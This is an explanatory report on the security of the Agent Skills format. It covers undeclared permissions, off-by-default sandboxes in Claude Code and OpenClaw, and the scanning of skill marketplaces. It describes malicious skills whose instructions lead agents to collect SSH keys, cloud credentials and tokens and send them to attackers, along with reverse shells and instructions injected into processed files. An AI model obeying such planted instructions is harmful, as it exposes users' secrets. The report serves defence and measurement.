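Four proposals in the standard's GitHub repository would add such a list, covering credentials, capabilities, environment access and required permissions. Pandey and colleagues found all four open on 28 August 2026, although the one for required permissions had been locked to further comments since March. None appears to have been adopted since. The Agent Skills specification has six fields, and Anthropic's current documentation still gives the same number. The compatibility field can mention that a skill needs internet access,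 but it holds up to 500 characters of free text, which a runtime can't reliably turn into a rule.

In *Agent Skills*, a blog post from the week the skill format became an open standard, Willison (2025) liked how short the specification was but called it "quite heavily under-specified".

Some projects are filling the gap themselves. In *SKILL.md format specification with native Agent UI dashboard support*, kovtcharov proposes permissions such as `filesystem:read` and `network:write` for GAIA, AMD's agent project, along with security tiers that run from experimental to code-signed. SkillGuard, a research system, has its own manifest. Other runtimes generally don't enforce such additions. Claude Code ignores a field it doesn't recognise and reports no error, so a skill with restricted permissions under GAIA would get the session's normal access there. The skill's author could put the permissions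 under the standard's metadata field, which accepts any keys, but nothing would require other runtimes to act on them.

### What 6,309 published skills could reach

Pandey and colleagues measured how much access published skills are built to use and how much of that access their authors declare. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 3,947 listings from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. They excluded the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that nobody installs.

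A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. The researchers then had an agent run nearly all the skills in a sandbox while they recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. A capability here means only that the skill contains something that could use that kind of access, and doesn't imply bad intent.

| Capability found in the skill's files | Share of listings |
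|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Reading credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the researchers counted as elevated. Combinations of capabilities matter more than individual ones, because a skill that reads credentials can leak them only if it can also send them out. The researchers found both capabilities in 397 listings, about 6% of the sample.

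The sandbox runs are less informative. The agent used a shell in only 518 listings, about one in twelve, but a single session exercises few of a skill's capabilities. In a smaller group, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it still used the shell every time, so shell use in the main runs can't be attributed to the skill.

Authors declared very little of this. Of the 6,061 listings with readable metadata, 770 (12.7%) used allowed-tools at all. Pandey and colleagues compared those 770 lists with the capabilities found in the files, over the five classes that both could express:

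- 457 (59%) left out at least one class that the skill could use.
- 304 (39%) included at least one class that it did not seem to need.
- 157 did both, for different classes.
- 166 (22%) matched.

The five classes exclude credentials and environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, because allowed-tools cannot specify them.

ClawHub's authors used the field more often, in 17.7% of listings against 9.9% on skillsmp, but 88% of their lists left something out, against 31% on skillsmp. The study doesn't explain this gap. One possible reason is that ClawHub's skills do more, so their authors have more to leave out. The researchers rated 66% of ClawHub's skills as carrying some risk, against 39% on skillsmp. Publishers' habits could also contribute, since skillsmp's publishers had 4.1 listings each on average and a few prolific ones may strongly affect its figure.

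All these figures come from a scanner built and operated by Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors. No outside party evaluated the scanner, and the full results are not public. The researchers read 140 listings by hand, but they did so to find malicious skills the scanner had missed, so the check gives no error rate for the capability labels. The broad findings, that many skills can run commands and few declare anything, would hold even if a fair number of labels were wrong. The 59% figure is less reliable because it depends on the scanner labelling each class correctly in each skill.

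### Why authors declare too little

Android developers tended to request too many permissions, because testing exposes a missing permission but not an unneeded one. Testing a skill may expose neither mistake. If the PDF skill's author omits the shell from allowed-tools, the skill still works and the user at most sees an extra prompt. If the author tests in a session that already allows shell commands, no prompt appears. Listing an unneeded tool has no visible effect. The list's accuracy therefore depends on the author's diligence.

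The errors also vary with how easily an author can name the access. Authors tended to leave out shell commands and network traffic, and to list file reading when the skill did not need it. File reading is a tool with an obvious name, but an author thinking in terms of the agent's tools may never consider a network request made by a line of code in extract.py.

An author can have a good reason to leave a tool out of allowed-tools, however. Listing a tool there removes its prompts, so an author who wants users to confirm each shell command should leave the shell out. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that an omission keeps the prompts in place, but they still count it as under-declaration. Their 59% figure therefore shows that the lists are poor guides to what skills can reach, but it doesn't show how many authors were careless. The 39% that listed unneeded tools may matter more for the user's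 immediate safety, because those entries remove prompts for actions the skill has no reason to take.

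## Skill growth and sandbox defaults in 2025 and 2026

Because skill authors declare so little, a user's protection depends mostly on the runtime's default settings. A year after Anthropic introduced the format, people had published about a million skills. As of July 2026, Claude Code and OpenClaw still left their sandboxes off by default. The dates only partly support the explanation that the marketplaces grew too fast for the safeguards.

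### From a Claude feature to a shared standard

Skills became public in October 2025. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced on 16 October, Barry Zhang of Anthropic said they grew out of a prototype that used Claude Code as a general-purpose agent. He wrote that skills followed naturally once his team realised that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (Bash is a command shell). The designers therefore assumed from the start that the agent could run commands and open files.

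Within weeks, programmers had published thousands of skills on GitHub and written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Anthropic made the skills format an open standard on 18 December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the same update let companies on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans manage their skills centrally.

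On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. By then more than 70 agent platforms supported skills. (Anthropic had donated MCP to the same foundation in December 2025, the month in which it opened the skill format, so the two handovers are easy to confuse.)

### Why the counts don't form one curve

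On the day of the transfer, Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. It didn't say whether copies of the same skill were counted separately, or who counted the installations.

Some earlier counts have a clearer scope. The security company Koi counted listings on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, in *ClawHavoc* (2026) and updated its figures on 16 February 2026. The antivirus company ESET reported how many unique skills it had scanned, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). Li and colleagues cite two other scans, one from a study published in January 2026 and one by the research group Air Security.

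| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Thousands | Skills on GitHub within weeks of the launch |
| January 2026 | 42,447 | Skills in a vulnerability study |
| 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | ClawHub listings |
| 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | ClawHub listings |
| March 2026 | 60,000 | Unique skills scanned by ESET |
| May 2026 | Almost 900,000 | Unique skills scanned by ESET |
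| 2026, month not given | 142,836 | Published skills scanned by Air Security |
| 22 October 2026 | 1 million | All published skills, by Anthropic's count |

The February count is 93% lower than the January count because the January study collected skills more widely, while Koi looked at one young marketplace. The difference does not reflect a decline in the number of skills.

The two ClawHub figures are the best measurement of growth in the table because the same company counted the same marketplace both times, about two weeks apart. Listings rose almost fourfold in that period. ESET's count rose fifteenfold between March and May, but it includes only the skills ESET had found and processed, and some of those added in April and May may have been online for months.

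The number of malicious skills ESET found rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the same period, while their share of everything it scanned fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. Malicious skills may not have become rarer in the marketplaces, because the share would also have fallen if ESET had started with skills that already looked suspicious and then widened its search.

ESET's figure for May and Anthropic's for October also can't be read as a single trend. Together they would imply that growth nearly stopped over the summer, just as more platforms were adopting the format. More likely, the two organisations differ in what they count as a separate skill. Air Security's scan covered about a sixth as many skills as ESET's count, which gives an idea of how much the total depends on which sources are searched.

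This uncertainty has little effect on the comparison with sandboxing. The skill format did not exist in September 2025. By the following summer, all the broader counts of published skills were in the hundreds of thousands except Air Security's, which was still well over a hundred thousand.

### What the runtimes did by default

Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox in the same month as skills. By 20 October 2025, four days after Zhang's comment, its documentation included instructions for turning the sandbox on with the command `/sandbox`. According to the documentation of 21 July 2026, users still had to enable it themselves.

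Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox to reduce approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly click "approve" stop looking at what they approve. The operating system limits what a sandboxed command can do, so Claude Code can run most commands without asking for approval.

OpenClaw also offers a sandbox. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* described it as optional, with tools running directly on the user's machine when it was off. The 9 July 2026 version explicitly states that the sandbox is off by default for every session.

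Docker Sandboxes, by contrast, is a separate product designed to isolate another company's agent inside a virtual machine. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a user who types `sbx run claude` gets Claude Code in a confined environment without choosing any further settings.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox available | By April 2026 | By 20 October 2025 | Part of the product |
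| On by default | No | No | Yes |
| Coverage when on | Tools, including the shell and file editing; optionally a browser | Shell commands and the programs they start | The whole agent |
| Files, by default | A separate workspace | Can read most of the computer, write only in the current folder | The current folder and a read-only store of skills |
| Network, by default | None | A prompt for each new domain | Blocked unless a rule allows the destination |
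| Credentials, by default | No environment variables from the user's machine | SSH keys and cloud credentials remain readable | None unless the user supplies them |
| Date of documentation | 9 July 2026 | 2 June 2026; still opt-in on 21 July | 25 November 2026 |

The details for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* states that the sandbox also covers commands from the PowerShell and Monitor tools, but not everything in a session. For example, permission rules control Claude Code's own file-reading tool instead.

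With the sandbox off, the PDF skill's extract.py can open the SSH keys in both OpenClaw and Claude Code. After the user runs `/sandbox` in Claude Code, the script can still read the keys, but Claude Code asks before letting it connect to an unfamiliar domain.

With OpenClaw's sandbox on, the script runs in a container with no network connection and only the files OpenClaw has put there. Those settings are much stricter than Claude Code's, but OpenClaw creates one container per agent by default, so all of an agent's skills share it. Under Docker, the script can read the folder with the invoice but not the rest of the user's disk.

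Claude Code also departs from the fail-safe principle when its sandbox is enabled. If the sandbox can't start because a package is missing or the operating system doesn't support it, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without isolation. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can retry it outside the sandbox, normally only with the user's approval.

Codex has its own command sandbox, which is awkward to combine with OpenClaw's. On some Ubuntu machines, the Codex sandbox can fail to start inside an OpenClaw container because it needs a kernel feature that the system restricts. OpenClaw also disables several Codex functions while its own sandbox is active, including the user's MCP servers, because they run in a process outside the container. To make their defaults compatible, vendors would have to solve problems like these as well as agree on a setting.

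### The ClawHub campaign

Koi began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed that 341 of the 2,857 skills there were malicious. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that 335 of them used the same trick. Their documentation looked professional, but it had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install something first.

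On Windows, the instructions led to an archive containing a program that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, they told the user to copy a script from a website and paste it into the Terminal. The script downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers were after cryptocurrency wallets, exchange keys, SSH keys and browser passwords.

They disguised the skills as wallet trackers, YouTube tools, trading bots and misspelled versions of ClawHub's name. ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least one week old to publish a skill.

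Later counts of malicious skills vary:

- Antiy CERT, a security response team, attributed at least 1,184 to twelve publisher accounts by 5 February, with 677 from a single account, according to Li and colleagues.
- Koi reported 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had over 10,700 listings.
- Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks carried malicious payloads, as Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reports.

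Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious skills and Koi's count of 824 can't be the same total measured at different times, unless ClawHub deleted many skills in between. The two firms may also have applied different tests, since Antiy grouped skills by the accounts that published them, while Koi scanned the marketplace. By Koi's figures, the malicious share fell from 12% to 8% in two weeks because ordinary listings grew faster than malicious ones.

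When users pasted the malware's script into the Terminal themselves, it ran under their account and outside OpenClaw, so a sandbox around the agent wouldn't have stopped it. A sandbox could have helped only if the agent carried out the fake prerequisites for the user, which an agent with an unrestricted shell might well do.

A few of the skills worked through the agent more directly. Two hid a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker enter commands remotely, inside otherwise working code. Another sent the agent's credentials from a file in the user's home directory to an outside address. If the user had turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, which has no network access by default, it would have blocked those connections.

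Li and colleagues give a somewhat different account, in which the skills directed agents to find and transmit credentials. This fits the skill that stole OpenClaw's credentials and may fit some that appeared later in February, but it does not fit the 335 skills with fake prerequisites, which made up almost all of Koi's original list. Unit 42 attributes the danger of malicious skills to the lack of isolation between a skill and its agent's authority, but most of these attackers tricked the user instead.

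### The July campaign and its 1.7 million installations

The July 2026 campaign relied much more on the agent. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes lookalike skills aimed at users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the web hosting company Vercel.

The Paperclip skills were harmless at first and gained installations before the attackers added malicious code on 11 July. The skills continued to trend on the registry for the rest of the month. A loader fetched a second program that collected credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the skills instructed agents to gather SSH keys, cloud credentials, access tokens for Git and package managers, database passwords and environment files, then send them to the attackers with details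 of the machine.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations across a whole family of skills. This is not a count of victims, because one person or machine can account for several installations, and the total includes installations from before 11 July, when the files were clean. Installing a skill copies a folder, so people who installed early and never updated would have kept a harmless version.

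The attackers may have inflated the installation count. Li and colleagues classify the campaign as ranking manipulation and describe a separate demonstration in which researchers inflated a skill's download count on the same registry. Their summary of the July campaign is less precise than Zenity's, since it describes one malicious skill that accumulated the installations throughout July. The number of people who lost credentials is unknown.

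The hosting platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of hearing about them, but users had to delete the copies on their machines by hand.

A default sandbox would have helped more against this campaign than against the fake prerequisites on ClawHub. Docker's sandbox would have kept the agent from reading SSH keys elsewhere on the machine and blocked connections to addresses that no rule allowed, but the agent could still have read environment files in the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox would have let a shell command read the keys, and the main obstacle to sending them out would have been the prompt about a new domain.

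### Whether growth explains the lag

Claude Code's default did not move towards isolation as the number of skills grew. Anthropic had a working sandbox within days of the first skills, when there were at most thousands of them, but still left it off by default nine months later. If growth had outrun the defaults, vendors should at least have been moving towards isolation, only more slowly than people were publishing skills.

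OpenClaw's record is shorter but also counts against the explanation. The ClawHub campaign became public on 1 February. Sandboxing was still optional in April and off by default in July, even though OpenClaw's developers had by then offered a fairly strict sandbox for at least two months. The attacks did lead to other changes. OpenClaw added a way to report skills, and Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes new scanning partnerships at both skills.sh and OpenClaw.

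The growth in skills made the unprotected default riskier, because it brought more users to the marketplaces and gave attackers a reason to follow. It may also have made the default harder to change, because many published skills now assume full access and some would fail in a sandbox. Apple and Mozilla had similar trouble with existing Mac programs and Firefox add-ons. That difficulty could explain why sandboxing stayed off by default as the marketplaces filled up, but not why Anthropic chose that default in October 2025.

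Turning these sandboxes on for everyone would cause trouble. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu block one of them until an administrator adds a security profile. On Windows, it runs only inside the Linux subsystem. OpenClaw's default backend needs Docker and a prepared image, which people who install OpenClaw through npm have to build with a separate command. A user whose first session failed because the image was missing might reasonably give up.

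Mac users have none of these problems, because Claude Code uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. Anthropic could have turned the sandbox on by default for macOS alone, but left it off there too, so installation problems can't be the whole reason.

Claude Code has broad read access and can run commands outside its sandbox in some cases, which suggests that Anthropic highly valued letting work continue. A stricter product would interrupt people more often, and some of them would turn the sandbox off.

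Anthropic promotes the sandbox as the more convenient option, since users who turn it on get fewer prompts, so a preference for convenience over sandboxing is too simple an explanation for leaving it off by default. Anthropic seems to have wanted to avoid breaking tasks that would otherwise work. This is an inference from the settings, and a default can also stay off through habit or because few users ask for a change.

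Docker Sandboxes ran Claude Code, supported skills and had isolation on by default, even as skill marketplaces grew. Docker also mounts its shared store of skills read-only, so an agent in one sandbox can't alter a skill that an agent in another will load.

Docker's customers, however, have already chosen isolation and expect to manage network rules and supply credentials separately. Docker therefore shows that a vendor could ship a confined agent, but it provides little evidence of how many ordinary Claude Code or OpenClaw users would tolerate one.

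Anthropic does sandbox skills on the Claude API, which is a better comparison in some respects because the vendor and the skill format are the same. Like Amazon with Lambda, Anthropic isolates code whose failures would affect its own machines.

That comparison is also imperfect, because people use Claude Code on a laptop so that it can work with their files, whereas a skill on the API receives only what a developer sends it. The API can therefore confine a skill without taking away much that its users want. Even so, it is difficult to blame the difference on the pace of publishing, since the same growing supply of skills was available to both products.

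Google could impose isolation on Android because it controlled the platform. No one has equivalent control over the 70 or more products that load skills. Anthropic could have written a sandbox requirement into the standard while it owned it, but it had no way to make Cursor or OpenClaw comply.

A steering committee from several companies will guide the skill format after its transfer to the Agentic AI Foundation, Angie Jones writes in announcing the move for the foundation. Anthropic has proposed that the roadmap begin with versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, though runtimes would not have to follow that guidance. On the day it announced the transfer, the foundation also took in OpenSandbox, contributed by Alibaba, as a separate project. In its announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) treats how agents gain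 skills and where they run safely as different layers of the technology.

Vendors can agree on common rules when they want to. In August 2026, Google announced Agent Plugins 1.0.0, a shared package format for skills and MCP servers. Maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel wrote it. According to ITmedia's *煩雑化するAIスキル・MCPに一石を投じる共通規格「Agent Plugins 1.0.0」* (2026), its manifest essentially contains two lines, the address of a schema and the plugin's name. Neither line specifies what the plugin needs to access. A folder layout is much easier to agree on, though, than a sandbox that works the same way on Windows, macOS and Linux.

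The lack of a common authority explains why the same skill has different access in different products, but not why any one product has the default it does. Anthropic can change Claude Code without anyone's permission. OpenClaw's developers have even more control because their project has both the runtime and its main marketplace, an arrangement similar to Google's control over Android and the Play Store.

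Vendor choice therefore explains the defaults better than skill growth does, although practical obstacles explain part of them on Linux and Windows. Some organisations can choose different defaults for their own staff, and may already have done so. An administrator can use three settings to make Claude Code start its sandbox, refuse to run without it and ignore requests to rerun a command outside it. Developers can still exempt individual commands, because Anthropic provides no way to lock the list of exemptions. People who install Claude Code or OpenClaw at home have no administrator, so they get the vendor's defaults.

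## Marketplace scanning as a substitute for isolation

OpenClaw responded to the ClawHub attacks mainly by scanning skills rather than confining them. On 2 February, the day after Koi's disclosure, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) announced that it could analyse OpenClaw skills. Later that month, OpenClaw began sending VirusTotal every skill on ClawHub (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026), but it left its own sandbox off by default.

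A marketplace has practical reasons to start with scanning. Vercel can remove or label a listing on skills.sh, but it doesn't control the runtimes that load the skill. OpenClaw's developers could have changed their runtime's default, but they could connect to an existing scanning service quickly and without breaking skills that people already used. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes tight confinement as "the opposite of what OpenClaw is designed to do". This slightly overstates the case, since OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, but it fits how people use the product.

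### From upload to verdict

Suppose the PDF skill's author publishes it on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the files into a ZIP archive with a record of the publisher and earlier versions. It always uses the same compression and timestamps, so identical contents produce an identical archive. It then computes the archive's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has already analysed the same archive, ClawHub gets the verdict immediately.

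When a skill needs a new analysis, ClawHub uploads its archive to VirusTotal. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads SKILL.md and then any scripts and other files it refers to. It summarises what the package does, including whether it downloads and runs outside code, touches sensitive data, uses the network or contains instructions that could make the agent behave unsafely. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on those judged suspicious but leaves them available, and blocks downloads of those judged malicious. It rescans all active skills daily.

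The scan starts only after publication, and OpenClaw doesn't say whether people can download a skill while they wait for the verdict.

ClawHub also runs its own scanner. Two of its verdicts, both on skills that offer to audit the security of an OpenClaw installation, show how much judgement these labels involve. In March, ClawHub (2026) rated one skill suspicious, with medium confidence. Its purpose was plausible, but it told the agent to fetch and run scripts from a GitHub repository that its metadata did not mention. In April, ClawHub rated the other benign, with high confidence, because it contained only instructions and asked for no credentials. ClawHub still advised unsure users to run it on a test or isolated machine.

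OpenClaw calls scanning "not a silver bullet" and the first of several layers. It expects scanning to catch known malware, suspicious behaviour in new code and compromised dependencies, but concedes that a malicious instruction in ordinary language won't match a virus signature and that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe. Although OpenClaw never presented scanning as a replacement for isolation, it serves as one for users who leave the sandbox off.

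### How many skills are dangerous

Published estimates range from under 0.2% to nearly half of all skills, mostly because researchers and marketplaces count different things.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected skills from skillsmp and a similar site, skills.rest, in December 2025. Removing duplicates, near-empty files and deleted repositories left 31,132 skills. They searched these for 14 patterns, including hidden instructions, code that collects environment variables, and dependencies without a fixed version. Two automatic scanners picked out 12,847 candidates, and the researchers then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess each one in context. This process flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the total, as having at least one pattern. When two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, 86.7% of those the system had flagged had a pattern, and the system had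 found 82.5% of all the skills with one.

About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity patterns such as unpinned dependencies, which are bad practice rather than attacks. Another 5.2% of all skills had high-severity patterns, which Liu and colleagues treat as strong signs of malicious intent. Their manual review suggests that this is too pessimistic, since they found clear signs of malice in only 23 of the 87 riskiest skills. They ask readers to treat the 26.1% of skills that were flagged as having "patterns warranting review".

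Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, then tried to establish intent in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026 and used pattern matching to narrow these to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a Docker container stocked with fake API and SSH keys, and recorded its system calls, file access and network traffic. In these runs, 762 candidates did something that needed explaining, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the others were legitimate tools with security functions, such as credential managers.

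The count of 157 is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were missed attacks, which would mean roughly 80 more across the whole group. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired within a minute, so their behavior remained unknown. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) documents a similar concentration on ClawHub, where 703 confirmed malicious skills came from 50 accounts.

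Before running any skills, the follow-up study matched patterns in 4.4% of them, compared with 26.1% in the first study. One likely reason is that the follow-up's list of patterns left out unpinned dependencies, the most common pattern in a sample that the first team had sorted by purpose.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. With nearly half of ClawHub's skills flagged, the warnings give users there little help in choosing.

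The choice of scanner accounts for much of the difference in failure rates between marketplaces. Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's open-source scanner themselves, and it failed 17% of the skills on ClawHub and 14% of those on skills.sh. They also compared the results of five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

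Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners raise false alarms because they judge a skill apart from the project it belongs to. A skill that reads cloud credentials looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. They had a model compare the skill with the rest of its GitHub repository in 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based classifier had rated as risky, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

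That figure excludes ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub repository to compare with. The model read at most a few hundred lines from each repository. A match shows that a skill fits its project, but the project itself could still be malicious. Two reviewers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but a sample that small is still consistent with a true malicious share of up to about 15%.

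The security companies Snyk and ESET each report malicious skills alongside a larger category with weaker evidence of malice. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 13.4% of 3,984 skills had a critical-level issue, and it counts 76 confirmed malicious payloads. According to the company's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk's staff confirmed those 76 by hand, counting republished copies separately, but did not have time to read everything their scanner flagged. ESET's scan of nearly 900,000 skills, which Help Net Security covered, found about 3,000 malicious skills and over 25,000 suspicious ones.

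| Category | Source | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub | 46.8% |
| At least one of 14 patterns | Liu and colleagues, first study | 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | Holzbauer and colleagues | skills.sh | 23% |
| Critical-level issue | Snyk | 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | Holzbauer and colleagues | SkillsDirectory | 6% |
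| Suspicious | ESET, per Help Net Security | Nearly 900,000 | About 3% |
| Malicious payload, confirmed by hand | Snyk | 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Malicious | ESET, per Help Net Security | Nearly 900,000 | About 0.3% |
| Malicious, confirmed by running the skill | Liu and colleagues, follow-up | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Plenty of legitimate software has text or code that matches a vulnerability pattern. Unit 42 traced 81.1% of the findings it classified to developer oversights, such as documentation errors, and 18.9% to hostile intent. A suspicious verdict also depends on where the scanner's makers set the threshold. Confirming malice requires judging intent, so someone must have watched the skill do harm or read it closely.

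Because malicious skills are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 160 of every 100,000 skills are malicious, as in the follow-up, and a scanner catches 82.5% of them and wrongly flags 5.8% of the rest. These error rates come from the first study, which measured patterns rather than malice, so they are only illustrative. The scanner would flag 132 malicious skills and about 5,800 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of its flags would be wrong. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would lose thousands of useful ones, which may be why ClawHub only attaches a warning.

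### What a scan before installation can't settle

Disguised skills have passed marketplace scanners. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 262 previously unreported malicious skills on three registries that already scan. Better detection could lower that number, but even a perfect scanner would miss dangers that aren't in the package when it is scanned.

A skill can have the agent download a script from a website each time it runs. If the script is harmless on the day of the scan, the scanner would be correct to label it benign, but the script's owner can replace it the next morning. ClawHub's daily scan would then find the skill's own files unchanged. In the July campaign on skills.sh, the attackers changed the skills themselves after people had installed them. TechRadar reports that Zenity Labs also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved for later attacks. The packages were empty,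 so a scan would have nothing to detect.

Strangers can sometimes take over skills listed on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, because these marketplaces' command-line tools download skills from GitHub instead of from a stored copy. If a developer renames a GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish different files at the listed address. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories, containing 121 skills, that were open to such a takeover. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the account names themselves to keep attackers out, and advised the marketplaces to distribute the files directly, as ClawHub does.

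Instructions in ordinary language raise a different difficulty, because one line, such as the PDF skill's "Install a text-recognition program", can lead to different actions on different machines. This matters for detection because 84.2% of the problems Liu and colleagues found in their 157 malicious skills were in SKILL.md, the instruction file, and only 8.5% were in executable code. Code Insight reads the instructions, but to judge them it has to predict what a different model will do with them on someone else's computer. The security company CertiK considers skills resistant to traditional scanning for much the same reason.

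A harmless skill can also do damage in use. A scan of the PDF skill doesn't cover the invoices it will later open, any of which could contain an injected instruction. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills that would each pass a review alone can be dangerous together, because the output of one can trigger a risky action in another. The paper presents a tool that looks for such chains, but more than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills in the test failed its checks, so a marketplace could hardly use it to decide what to admit.

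### Scanning compared with containment

Scanning skills is cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about $24 in model fees to compare 3,000 skills with their repositories. At their rate of just under one cent each, covering all 238,180 skills in their dataset would cost about $2,300. Scanning also happens centrally, so a single decision to block a skill protects everyone who hasn't yet installed it, and users have nothing to configure. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported.

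Scanning can also stop some attacks that a sandbox can't, such as the fake prerequisites in the first ClawHub campaign. A scanner that reads SKILL.md can flag such an instruction before anyone follows it. VirusTotal warned about such setup steps in February.

Marketplace scanning doesn't cover copies that people have already installed. In April, VirusTotal presented two experimental plugins that let agents check files against its database while they work. By default, the agent carries on if it can't reach the database. Users can turn on blocking, but VirusTotal says this covers only exact copies of files it has already flagged. The plugins automatically submit new compiled programs for analysis but never scripts or Markdown files, so a newly written malicious SKILL.md would normally go unexamined.

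Containment works even if nobody recognises the attack. If the PDF script runs without a network connection and can open only the invoices folder, it can't send anyone the user's SSH keys. This is true whether the script's author was malicious, an attacker replaced the file later, or text in an invoice misled the agent.

CertiK's *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that OpenClaw's sandboxing is too optional, too coarse and too dependent on how each user sets it up to serve as the default boundary. According to U.Today, CertiK wants third-party skills to run in a sandbox by default and to declare the resources they need, with the runtime enforcing the list. CertiK recommends keeping OpenClaw away from sensitive data and valuable assets until such protections are common.

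CertiK concedes that people will bypass a sandbox that interrupts them constantly or breaks too many skills. Its proposal for declared permissions also relies on skill authors, few of whom currently declare any. But OpenClaw's existing sandbox sets the same limits for all of an agent's skills, so its developers could turn it on by default without permission lists from skill authors.

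## Why an agent's minimum permissions are hard to fix in advance

Shared limits like those in OpenClaw's sandbox have to be wide enough for everything a user might ask of the agent, so they allow far more than most requests need.

### The excess on a single task

Let *R*(*t*) be the set of permissions that task *t* requires. To handle every task without asking for more permissions, an agent must hold *G*, the union of all the sets *R*(*t*), throughout the session. During task *t*, it doesn't need the permissions in *G* minus *R*(*t*).

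Suppose a programmer uses one agent for three kinds of work that together require five permissions: reading files, writing files, running commands, accessing the network, and using a token to publish packages under the programmer's name.

| Task | Required permissions | Excess in a shared session |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a PDF | Read | Four: write, execute, network, publishing token |
| Fixing a failing test | Read, write, execute | Two: network, publishing token |
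| Publishing a release | All five | None |

An agent's most demanding task determines the permissions it holds during all its other tasks, even if that task is rare. If the programmer publishes one release for every 99 PDF summaries, the agent holds the publishing token for all 100 tasks but needs it for only one. Adding a fourth kind of task cannot shrink *G*. If that task needs a sixth permission, the excess for each of the first three kinds grows by one.

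Counting permissions also doesn't show what they allow in combination. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) makes this point about what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In the PDF summary, the unneeded network access would provide that outside channel.

Three separate programs would avoid the excess. A PDF reader would hold one permission, a test tool three and a release tool five. Each program's developer would know its job, which Android's fixed manifests depend on, and the user would pick the task by opening the right program. With an agent, the user types all three requests into the same box. Three agent sessions with different permissions would work for this example, but the user would have to sort every request first. A request like "fix the test and publish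 if it passes" would have to go to the session with all five permissions.

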